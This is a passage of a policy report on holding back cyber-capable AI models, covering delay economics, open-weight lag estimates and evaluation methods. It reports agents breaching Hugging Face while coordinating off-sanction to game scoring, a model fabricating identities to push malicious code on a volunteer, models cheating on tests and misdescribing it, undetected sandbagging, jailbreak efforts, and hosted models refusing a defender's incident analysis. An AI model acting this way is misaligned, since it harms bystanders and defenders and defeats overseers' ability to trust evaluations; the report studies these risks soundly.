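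Software companies keep shipping new code with new bugs. If a tenth of the original number of flaws is always present, the best hold under the formula rises from 120 days to 155. If a quarter is always present, the daily harm never falls below c, and the only end date the formula gives is L, when a rival arrives. In practice, a regulator who waits for clean software would hold the model until then.

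In practice, the stock of vulnerabilities has been growing. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described an exponential rise in vulnerabilities after a run of critical disclosures nicknamed "Black October". Uren expects a wave of discoveries with each new model, so patching the flaws found with one generation would still leave others to be found with the next. Developers can introduce fewer new vulnerabilities by checking their code with the best models before shipping it.

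A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used an open-weight model to turn fixes that Mozilla had published into working attacks on six Firefox releases before the updates reached users. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed. Attackers may not even need the fix. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, relayed a developer's account of using his own AI agents to find a flaw before the public patch, starting from a rough idea of what it was about.

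A hold that produces hundreds of fixes also gives attackers with older models hundreds of clues about the flaws. This risk is missing from the simple model, in which a flaw is harmless once patched and attackers do nothing until day h. Mozilla's users benefit from its head start only if they get the updates quickly.

If the hold keeps the model from everyone, including defenders, nobody can use it to patch anything, and the 60-day clock starts only on release. The harm after release is 346 however long the hold lasts, and a 90-day hold raises the total to 436, so the best hold is zero days. The case for a patching hold depends more on early access for defenders than on any other assumption.

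### What the economics of disclosure adds

Security researchers have faced a smaller version of this problem for decades. Someone who finds a flaw in a company's software can tell the company privately and wait, or publish at once. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models the choice as a game in which a coordinator decides how long to keep the flaw secret and the vendor decides when to release a patch. In this model, the best deadline gives the vendor enough time to write the patch but is short enough that the vendor has a reason to hurry. The industry settled on 90 days, sometimes with 30 more.

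The simple model leaves out that second effect because it assumes that patching speed doesn't depend on the length of the hold. If Arora and colleagues are right about vendors, they would patch faster under a hold with an announced end date, because an open-ended hold puts less pressure on them. None of the government's holds in 2026 had a published end date.

Canann (2019), in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, found that disclosing a flaw through an update can be the best policy only when hackers can easily search for unknown flaws. If searching is hard, the update may reveal a flaw they would not have found. AI makes searching easier, which weakens the case for keeping flaws secret.

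*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies the disclosure game to the release of AI models. A laboratory chooses how many weeks defenders have a new model before attackers do. A defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit. Each step has some probability of succeeding each week. A panel of five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated these probabilities from benchmark results.

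When both sides got each new model at the same time, better models didn't help the defender. From GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's losses barely changed. When the attacker stayed one generation behind, attack frequency fell to 0.26 and the defender's losses fell by more than a quarter. An embargo on both sides did not create this gap between attacker and defender. An early release to defenders was the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations, depending on which pair of models the researchers compared.

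The calculation gave a 24-week window for Mythos Preview. That figure is less certain than the case for letting defenders go first, because it assumes two vulnerabilities and depends on a cost of delay that Landolt and colleagues had to choose. With one vulnerability, the window is 12 weeks.

Both the simple model and theirs treat the rival's date as known or irrelevant. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, makes it random, along with the time that defenders need to put protection in place. The chance that defenders finish before attackers find a substitute and before the public release is

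μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate per year at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and τ is the length of the window in years. Commey's illustrative rates imply that defenders need about five months on average and attackers about a year. A 90-day window then succeeds 42% of the time, and no window, however long, does better than 72%. If defenders instead need two years and attackers three months, even a full year succeeds only 11% of the time. A date on the calendar says little about a head start unless someone also knows how fast the defenders work.

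### What delay costs, and who pays

Nobody has a good estimate of c. Landolt and colleagues found no public data that would determine it, so they tried a range of values. Most of the available evidence is testimony from people with a stake in the answer. Amodei called Anthropic's own delays "costly" for both commercial release and internal use, but gave no figure in the passages Johnson quoted.

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro points out that companies often develop models in months, so a federal review could take up much of a model's time at the frontier. He adds that uncertainty discourages investment, and that foreign companies and publishers of open weights would carry on regardless. He was arguing against mandatory approval in May 2026, before any government hold had taken place, and he relied on comparisons with other industries.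 His point about foreign models corresponds to L in this report's model. It limits how long a hold is useful, but it doesn't show that a short hold is useless.

Delaying a release can also hurt defenders. Uren, citing the Wall Street Journal, notes that in the spring of 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give another 70 companies access to Mythos Preview. Any of those companies that would have used the model to search its own code for flaws lost time. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that such limits hurt defenders more than attackers. Attackers can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, and they have reason to avoid hosted models whose owners watch for abuse. Defenders are more numerous, control the software under attack and would gain more from the best tools. He therefore wants strong cyber abilities to be widely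 available on hosted models, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse.

In Commey's model, withholding an AI model gives attackers a relative advantage, as Saxe claims, if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. A well-funded criminal group may steal a model or buy access through an intermediary, while a small hospital can do neither. But a public release also helps opportunists who would never have found a substitute.

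Restrictive safeguards can impose similar burdens after the hold ends. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, it first sent records of the attack to hosted frontier models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The company finished the analysis with an open-weight model on its own machines, as Commey recounts. A regulator that ends a hold early in return for stricter classifiers may therefore shift a burden onto defenders without removing it.

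The company's cost of waiting also differs from society's. A developer loses sales during a hold but doesn't bear most of the damage from attacks, so it may end the hold too soon. According to Commey, a company that earns more from exclusive access may make the opposite error and restrict its model for longer than the public interest requires. The formula needs society's values for a and c, which aren't in a developer's accounts.

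### Would a 90-day hold achieve little?

On 8 May 2026, while the White House was considering a formal review of new models, Uren argued on the website Lawfare that a 90-day hold on Mythos or GPT-5.5 "probably won't achieve as much as we'd like". He relied on an experiment by Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, who had used older commercial and open-weight models, directed by his own software, to find some of the same bugs Mythos had found. Uren concluded that an expert with an old model isn't far behind a novice with a new one. GPT-5.5 was also already on general sale, and the UK's AI Security Institute had found that it might be better than Mythos at cyber tasks, so only its safeguards kept attackers from using a comparable capability.

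In the model, Uren's claim means that L is close to zero for skilled attackers. If that were true of every attacker, a 90-day hold would lose 90 units of benefit and prevent no harm. If it is true only of skilled attackers, the result depends on their share of the harm.

This example again uses a/c = 4, with no rival for the remaining attackers. If all of them need the new model, a 90-day hold prevents harm worth 224 and costs 90, for a net gain of 134. If experts with older tools would do half of the damage anyway, the hold prevents 112, and the net gain shrinks to 22. If they would do three-quarters of it, the hold prevents only 56, for a net loss of 34. The hold breaks even when about 40% of the harm would come from people who can't manage without the new model.

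Provos's experiment doesn't show which side of that line the world is on, because he looked for bugs that Mythos had already found. It's unclear how many new ones he would have discovered. Finding a bug is also only part of an attack. Landolt's simulated panel put Mythos Preview's largest offensive gain in building exploits, where the weekly chance of success rose from 0.14 to 0.26, but these figures are language models' estimates, not measurements.

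Uren would prefer the government to monitor before it acts, tracking how many unknown flaws each new model finds, how severe they are, whether vendors fix them, and what older and open-weight models can find. This data would help estimate a, L and the patching rate, but not how many attackers depend on easy public access, which Commey lists as unmeasured.

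## How soon others catch up, and other limits of a hold

A hold prevents misuse only while attackers have no other source of the same capability. In the delay model, that period ends on day L, when a rival or an open-weight model catches up. Estimates of this lag range from two to ten months, depending on the test and who runs it. Most estimates for cyber skills fall between four and seven months.

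### The overall gap

Each estimate is the time between an open-weight model's release and that of the first closed model (one whose weights stay private) that did equally well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index designed to compare models across years. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, came out on 1 December and was 175 days behind.

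Other indexes give figures in between. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tends to find larger gaps. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own results implied about two. CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

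p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI then estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, weighting cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally. On its scale, 400 more points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving. CAISI calculates the lag from the date when an American model first reached DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability.

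DeepSeek had picked the benchmarks in its own report. CAISI fixed its list before seeing the results and included tests it kept private. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on several of them. *How far behind are open models* found a similar split across 17 benchmarks, with a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even by accident, so a regulator should give private tests more weight.

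### The gap in cybersecurity

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind frontier models on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks, graded from novice to expert, and several "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack in a long series of steps. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on the short tasks and Opus 4.5 from the previous November on the ranges. AISI put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It was less confident in the range comparison because it had fewer ranges than tasks.

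CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found the model's cyber skills on par with those of Opus 4.6. It rated GLM-5.2 on par overall with GPT-5.2, which was released in December, so Z.ai was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability.

Kimi K3 showed the opposite pattern in July. It was only 95 days behind on Raschka's index, but the joint UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment found it far below the best American models at cyber tasks. In 41 exploit-building tasks, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so in about 20. It reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models. Still, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, on a network with no active defenders. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported stronger results. Kimi K3 solved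 tasks from a set on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models had first succeeded on that set in early 2026.

The difference was smaller in the next generation of models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, compared the two models on three new ranges with stronger defences. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 on 9 June, 148 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. AISI concluded that the gap was about the same as in July, but that the capability available to anyone had risen.

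The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, disputes the common assumption of a six-month lead. It cites an unnamed American developer, which reported in September that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, announced five months earlier. Lee and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 further back on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks. Both findings can be true, because a model can match an older one at building exploits and still trail it on a wider set of tasks. Although the committee was also arguing against American dependence on Chinese models, the five-month gap it reports falls within AISI's range.

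| Open-weight model | Overall lag | Cyber lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months (CAISI) | 5 months on short tasks, more than 7 on ranges (AISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | 6 months (CAISI) | 4 to 7 months (AISI) |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days (Raschka) | No figure, but well below the frontier (UK AISI / CAISI) |
| GLM-5.3 | No figure | 6 to 7 months (Lee and Barry) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days (Raschka) | About 5 months, from the dates of the models that AISI compared |
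| Amazon Ergo | 175 days (Raschka) | No figure |

### Turning a lag into a limit

A regulator would have to adjust these numbers before using them in a rule, because most are measured from the closed model's public release, while a patching hold starts when defenders first get the model. If partners receive a model in April and the public in June, a rival that arrives in November is five months behind by the published measure, but defenders have had the model for seven months. A hold can therefore shrink the measured gap even if no rival has moved faster. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

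Open-weight models also improve in jumps. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Fable 5.1, but it also passed the lower score that Fable 5 had reached on 9 June. If it was the first open-weight model to do so, open-weight models took 148 days to match Fable 5. How long a capability stays scarce therefore depends partly on whether its developer launches just before or just after a rival's big release.

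If others take four to seven months to catch up on cyber capability, the 120-day hold in the delay model's main example is just short enough to end before they do. With a lag of 64 days, they would catch up about halfway through the hold. AISI warns that its July result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match later jumps in capability, so the short end of the range is safer for planning.

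The capability also gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or by nearly half in 90 days. AISI paid about $85 for one long attempt at a simulated network with Opus 4.6. It estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. An attacker can then run the model at home, where no cloud provider can see the activity.

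### Whether older models can already do the work

Attackers may not have to wait for an equally capable model. Security researcher Bruce Schneier told WIRED in June that smaller open models, sometimes working together, could match Mythos with more sophisticated prompting (*'Dangerous' AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*). Uren (2026) took a similar view later that month in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*.

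Schneier gave a judgement, and the available tests cover only parts of the job. In the tests by Niels Provos and Anthropic, the models only had to repeat earlier results. It is much easier to find a bug when you know that it exists and roughly what it looks like than when you start with a million lines of unexamined code.

The main benchmarks leave out the same step. ExploitBench gives a model a vulnerable copy of Chrome's JavaScript engine and the patch that fixes it, then scores how powerful an attack the model can build. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the marks and Mythos Preview 57%, so the debate still mattered for that stage of an attack in early July. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on another benchmark, CyberGym, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But CyberGym tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, and the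 figures came from Z.ai.

Z.ai also says that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel. This is better evidence that the models can find flaws, but the total doesn't show how much expert help they had or how many of the flaws Mythos would have found. A fairer test would give each model the same unexamined code and budget, then count new flaws, false alarms and hours of human work.

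When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, Logan Graham, who leads its frontier red team, told WIRED that people should prepare for such abilities to be widely available in "6, 12, 24 months". The six-month figure was close for exploit-building. A 24-month hold would have lasted more than a year after it stopped protecting anyone.

### Theft, copying and foreign releases

The lag estimates assume that rivals build their own models, but a thief could end the exclusive period much sooner. The weights exist once training ends, and a hold does not protect them from theft. If a foreign intelligence service copies them on the first day, L is zero for that service, and from then on the hold mainly keeps the model from the service's targets. The service can also run the model without the developer's classifiers.

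A developer may not notice that its model weights have been stolen, so a regulator can't tell when theft has undermined a hold. Requiring developers to secure the weights would help more than changing the release date. Government testing can add to the danger if an agency keeps its own copy of the weights, because that gives thieves a second target.

Copying a model through its answers is slower, and a hold can delay it. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American frontier models and replicate their abilities. A rival can't collect answers from a model that nobody outside the company can use. If copying accounts for much of the rivals' progress, a hold therefore pushes L back as well as using up part of it. Rules based on nationality, like the Commerce Department's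 in June, protect less well than a hold against someone who uses a false account.

Copying probably explains only part of the progress in hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason for Kimi K3's weak cyber results. A plausible explanation is that American classifiers block many answers about exploits, leaving a copier with few examples. Z.ai instead trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, which requires no access to an American model.

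A US hold also doesn't bind foreign developers. Z.ai chose to delay GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it tested the model and gave selected security partners access. In late October the French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4, The Next Web reported. Attackers use such releases. The House committee cites public reports that the attacker behind a series of breaches at large South Korean banks this autumn used a Chinese-made tool with a DeepSeek model.

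The lag could lengthen if Beijing restricted exports of Chinese models. Hogue-Spears reported in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* that China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July about limiting overseas access to their most advanced models. Z.ai and Moonshot have published the weights of stronger models since then.

### Use inside the company

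A developer can keep using a model during a hold. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* calls it the first reported case of frontier models breaching an outside company's defences during a laboratory's own evaluation. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the government had held back and then cleared, and the other was a more capable model.

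The evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, seemingly mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

No outside customer was involved in this incident, so a longer hold on Sol's public release would not have prevented it. A hold could even increase this kind of risk if the company uses the time to run more tests in environments that fail to contain the agents. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take control of computers across the internet. This is a forecast by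 the head of a competing laboratory, though he was also arguing for limits on his own company.

A company can also use a held model to help build its successor. Amodei says that AI's growing role in developing new AI has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. If he is right, a company that uses its model privately for four months may end the hold further ahead of everyone else than it began. He wants outside evaluators working inside each company to examine training as well as finished models, which would cover work that a rule on release dates does not.

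### The objection about concentrated power

While a model is on hold, only the developer, the government and approved partners have it. That private lead is one reason to distrust holds altogether. ORF Middle East objects that only a few hundred organisations have access to the most cyber-capable American models, and that nobody can predict who will be attacked next and put them on the list. It argues that restrictions have shifted the leading open releases to China without curbing attacks, and that most countries may have to build their defences on open-weight models for now.

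Defenders of holds can fairly say that the concentration is temporary for any single model. The developer has the model first even without a hold, and at current lags an open-weight equivalent arrives within months. But if every new model gets a four-month hold, the approved group is always four months ahead, even though each hold ends on time.

People can benefit from a model they can't use. For example, everyone who updates Firefox gets the fixes Mozilla made with Mythos Preview. This works for widely used software, but much less well for an organisation's private systems, or for a company investigating a break-in, as Hugging Face was when it turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

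## Testing a model's cyber capability before release

Testers have to judge an unreleased model's danger from exercises, because nobody has observed criminals using it. These exercises range from exam questions to attacks on software in everyday use. The more realistic ones cost more and are harder to score.

| Test | What the model must do | What a pass shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
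| Question set | Answer questions about computer security | It knows the facts | Whether it can act on them |
| Capture-the-flag exercise | Break into a small, deliberately flawed system and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag" | It has a particular skill | The many connected steps of a real attack |
| Cyber range | Attack a simulated network in a long series of steps | It can plan and complete a whole attack | Live defenders, in most ranges so far |
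| Exploit benchmark | Turn a known flaw in real software into a working attack | It can exploit flaws that others have found | The search for the flaw |
| Search of real software | Find and exploit flaws that nobody has reported | It can attack products that people use | A known number of flaws to score against |

### From exam questions to simulated networks

Question sets are the quickest test. AISI says the usual method is to give a model hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. A model that can explain an attack may still fail to carry one out, so a high score is weak evidence of danger. A very low score is more useful, because a model without the basic knowledge is unlikely to pass the harder tests.

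AISI has 96 capture-the-flag tasks, which require the model to act, and uses 70 of them to compare models over time. It grades these 70 by the experience a person would need. Eighteen require a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 require one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and eight expert tasks require more than ten. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

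The institute also converts these results into a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The margin is unknown because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

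Cyber ranges test whether a model can combine these skills. The institute's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. A human expert would need an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

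AISI later received a checkpoint of Mythos Preview from later in its development. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes that range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and never finished Cooling Tower.

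At a success rate of three in ten, an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and spoil the next one. These two ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The ranges AISI used in December have stronger defences.

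More realistic tests can also endanger outsiders. In July the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times on two ranges with open internet access, including 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access. Tighter limits protect bystanders, but they may hide what a model could do for an attacker without those limits.

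### Attacks on real software

Exploit benchmarks such as ExploitBench use real programs but give the model the location of the flaw. FrontierCyber, built by the security company Irregular, is harder because the model must find the flaw itself. It sets a goal on current software or hardware, with no planted flaw or prepared route. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

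Irregular sorts the challenges by expected difficulty, but the results don't follow that order. Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither solved any of the seven Elite challenges. A rule that held back any model able to solve "Hard" challenges would therefore depend on labels that don't reliably match difficulty.

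OpenAI also tested Astra against widely used, well-protected products. Its experts gave the model source code and standard research tools, let it run up to 64 helper agents, and supervised without offering ideas. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. Astra also found a way to gain extra privileges on an operating system within 12 hours.

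These tests come closest to measuring the ability that worries governments, but they are hard to score. Nobody knows how many flaws a browser contains, so there is no maximum score. If a model finds nothing, the cause could be a weak model or sound software. The tests also took place in a laboratory, where nobody was watching for an intruder.

### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the public evidence in June. It merged about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval of one to five months).

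Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws. Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that still separated the best models, so it used indirect evidence. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic had given its partners access to Mythos Preview. But the partners also received up to $100 million in credits to pay for the work, and a well-funded search with an older model might have found many of the same flaws.

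The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had already scanned their code with several AI products. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. Either those tools were about as good as Mythos Preview, or they had left few flaws to find.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but that its gain in finding them was uncertain. When searching for flaws, its main advantage was probably fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity, which save human reviewers time. If so, holding back the model denied attackers a large gain in exploitation, while defenders outside Project Glasswing lost less because they could find many of the same flaws with older models and more manual checking.

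### Why one score can't set a date

The results depend heavily on how long testers let a model work. Models process text in tokens, pieces about as long as a short word, and testers cap the number to control costs. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the cap from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lengthened the best models' time horizon from roughly two hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so a low cap understates their capability the most.

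A low token cap can produce a miss, in which a regulator clears a model that it should have held. Suppose an agency allows 10 million tokens per attempt. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million, so Mythos Preview would score zero out of ten and might pass as safe. An attacker who allowed 100 million tokens could expect it to succeed about three times in ten on a similar network. Mythos Preview costs more to run than Opus 4.6, for which AISI paid about $85 an attempt, but the difference would hardly deter an organised criminal group. To avoid this, the agency could plot completed steps against tokens used. If the line is still rising at the cap, the score is only a lower limit on the model's capability.

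Testing an early checkpoint can cause the same error. Epoch AI traced part of the dispute about Mythos Preview to people who had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview. Those two were close, but the version that Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. An agency that tests a model a month before launch may likewise be testing a weaker version than the one the company will sell.

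Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI retired its own capture-the-flag tasks and another benchmark, CVE-Bench, because its models were scoring too close to the maximum. By July, the leading models were also close to completing The Last Ones on average. If a regulator sets its threshold on a test like this, several generations of models may all pass, and the regulator won't be able to tell from their scores which is more dangerous.

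Memorization can cause the opposite error, a false alarm. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks are based on published flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of them were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used that to break in.

A weaker model could also score 100% if it could exploit 30 of the 41 flaws through skill and remembered the solutions to the other 11. It would score about 73% on new flaws of the same difficulty, so a regulator who held back every model above 90% would hold this one back by mistake. Astra's perfect score alone could not distinguish it from such a model, but a second test did. OpenAI built a new set of 20 flaws that had become public after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also used two flaws that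 nobody had reported.

Cheating can also inflate scores. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes broke the rules of a cyber test, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or probing the scoring software. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute reads transcripts by hand to keep successful cheating out of its published results. It can't rely on asking the models, because they often failed to mention the cheating or described it as allowed. Reading transcripts takes time, so an agency that rushes to meet a launch date is more likely to accept an inflated score.

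A model that recognises a test might also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI's researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it was able to underperform without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra held back in its cyber tests, but a low score from a model with this ability is weaker evidence of safety than a low score from one that can't deceive its testers.

### Capability and remaining risk

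Testers often switch off a developer's safeguards to measure everything the model can do. AISI did this with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and the public can't buy either model in that form. A regulator who wants to know what a launch would give attackers also has to test the product with its safeguards on.

With their safeguards off, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model and would get the same score. With safeguards on, Claude Opus 4.8 answers the cybersecurity requests that Fable 5's classifiers catch. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a test of long attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 16.6%, according to figures that Epoch AI collected from Anthropic. These scores are rough limits on what an attacker could get from Fable 5. The attacker would have about the ability of Opus 4.8 if the classifiers catch every request, and that of Mythos 5 if the attacker gets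 round them completely.

The remaining risk depends on how hard it is to get from the lower limit to the upper one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that outsiders, who were offered rewards for breaking the safeguards, spent more than 1,000 hours trying. They found no universal jailbreak, a method that makes the model behave as if it had no safeguards. One partner tried single harmful requests with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. However, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test.

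That last result deserves more weight than the many failures. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, they can share it, and everyone who has it can use nearly the full model until the company blocks it. So a regulator can't just discount the model's capability by the share of requests blocked. It also needs to know how quickly the company notices and responds to new jailbreaks.

For open weights, and for a hosted model whose weights someone has stolen, the test with safeguards off is the one that counts.

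### The companies' cyber thresholds

OpenAI has the most explicit threshold of the three leading American developers. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what protections a model needs, has a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.
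- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, from start to finish, when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol and its earlier models no higher than High. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first Critical model. It had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards, and it released the model on 3 September with limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI therefore treats the Critical threshold as requiring stronger safeguards, including during its own use of the model, and not as a ban on release.

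Even this explicit definition leaves room for judgement. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully protected target, while OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI took the cautious view, but another company might have argued that this evidence did not cover "many" critical systems and kept its model at High.

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its cyber abilities, yet its main safety policy has no cyber threshold. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage important work, and one for automated research. It covers only risks Anthropic considers catastrophic. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's latest risk report has no chapter on hacking and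 no formal rating for it, although more of the document's changes concern hacking than any other subject. Outsiders could not have used the policy's thresholds to predict the hold on Mythos Preview, and can't use them to predict when Anthropic would hold the next model.

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cyber level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected damage. OpenAI's Critical level instead depends on what a model can do with little or no human help. A model that greatly speeds up skilled criminals but cannot finish an attack without them could therefore cross Google DeepMind's threshold and stay below OpenAI's. If the companies kept their own definitions, a regulator who ordered a hold "at the developer's highest cyber level" would treat similar models differently.

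### What a classified benchmark gains and loses

The classified benchmark that Executive Order 14409 requires could give every American developer the same threshold. Because the tasks are secret, a company can't train its model on them. The government can also base tasks on flaws that nobody has fixed yet, which would be dangerous to publish. OpenAI does this on a small scale with its internal Sandbox Bench, where nearly all 22 challenges are based on unreported flaws. Astra solved ten of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one.

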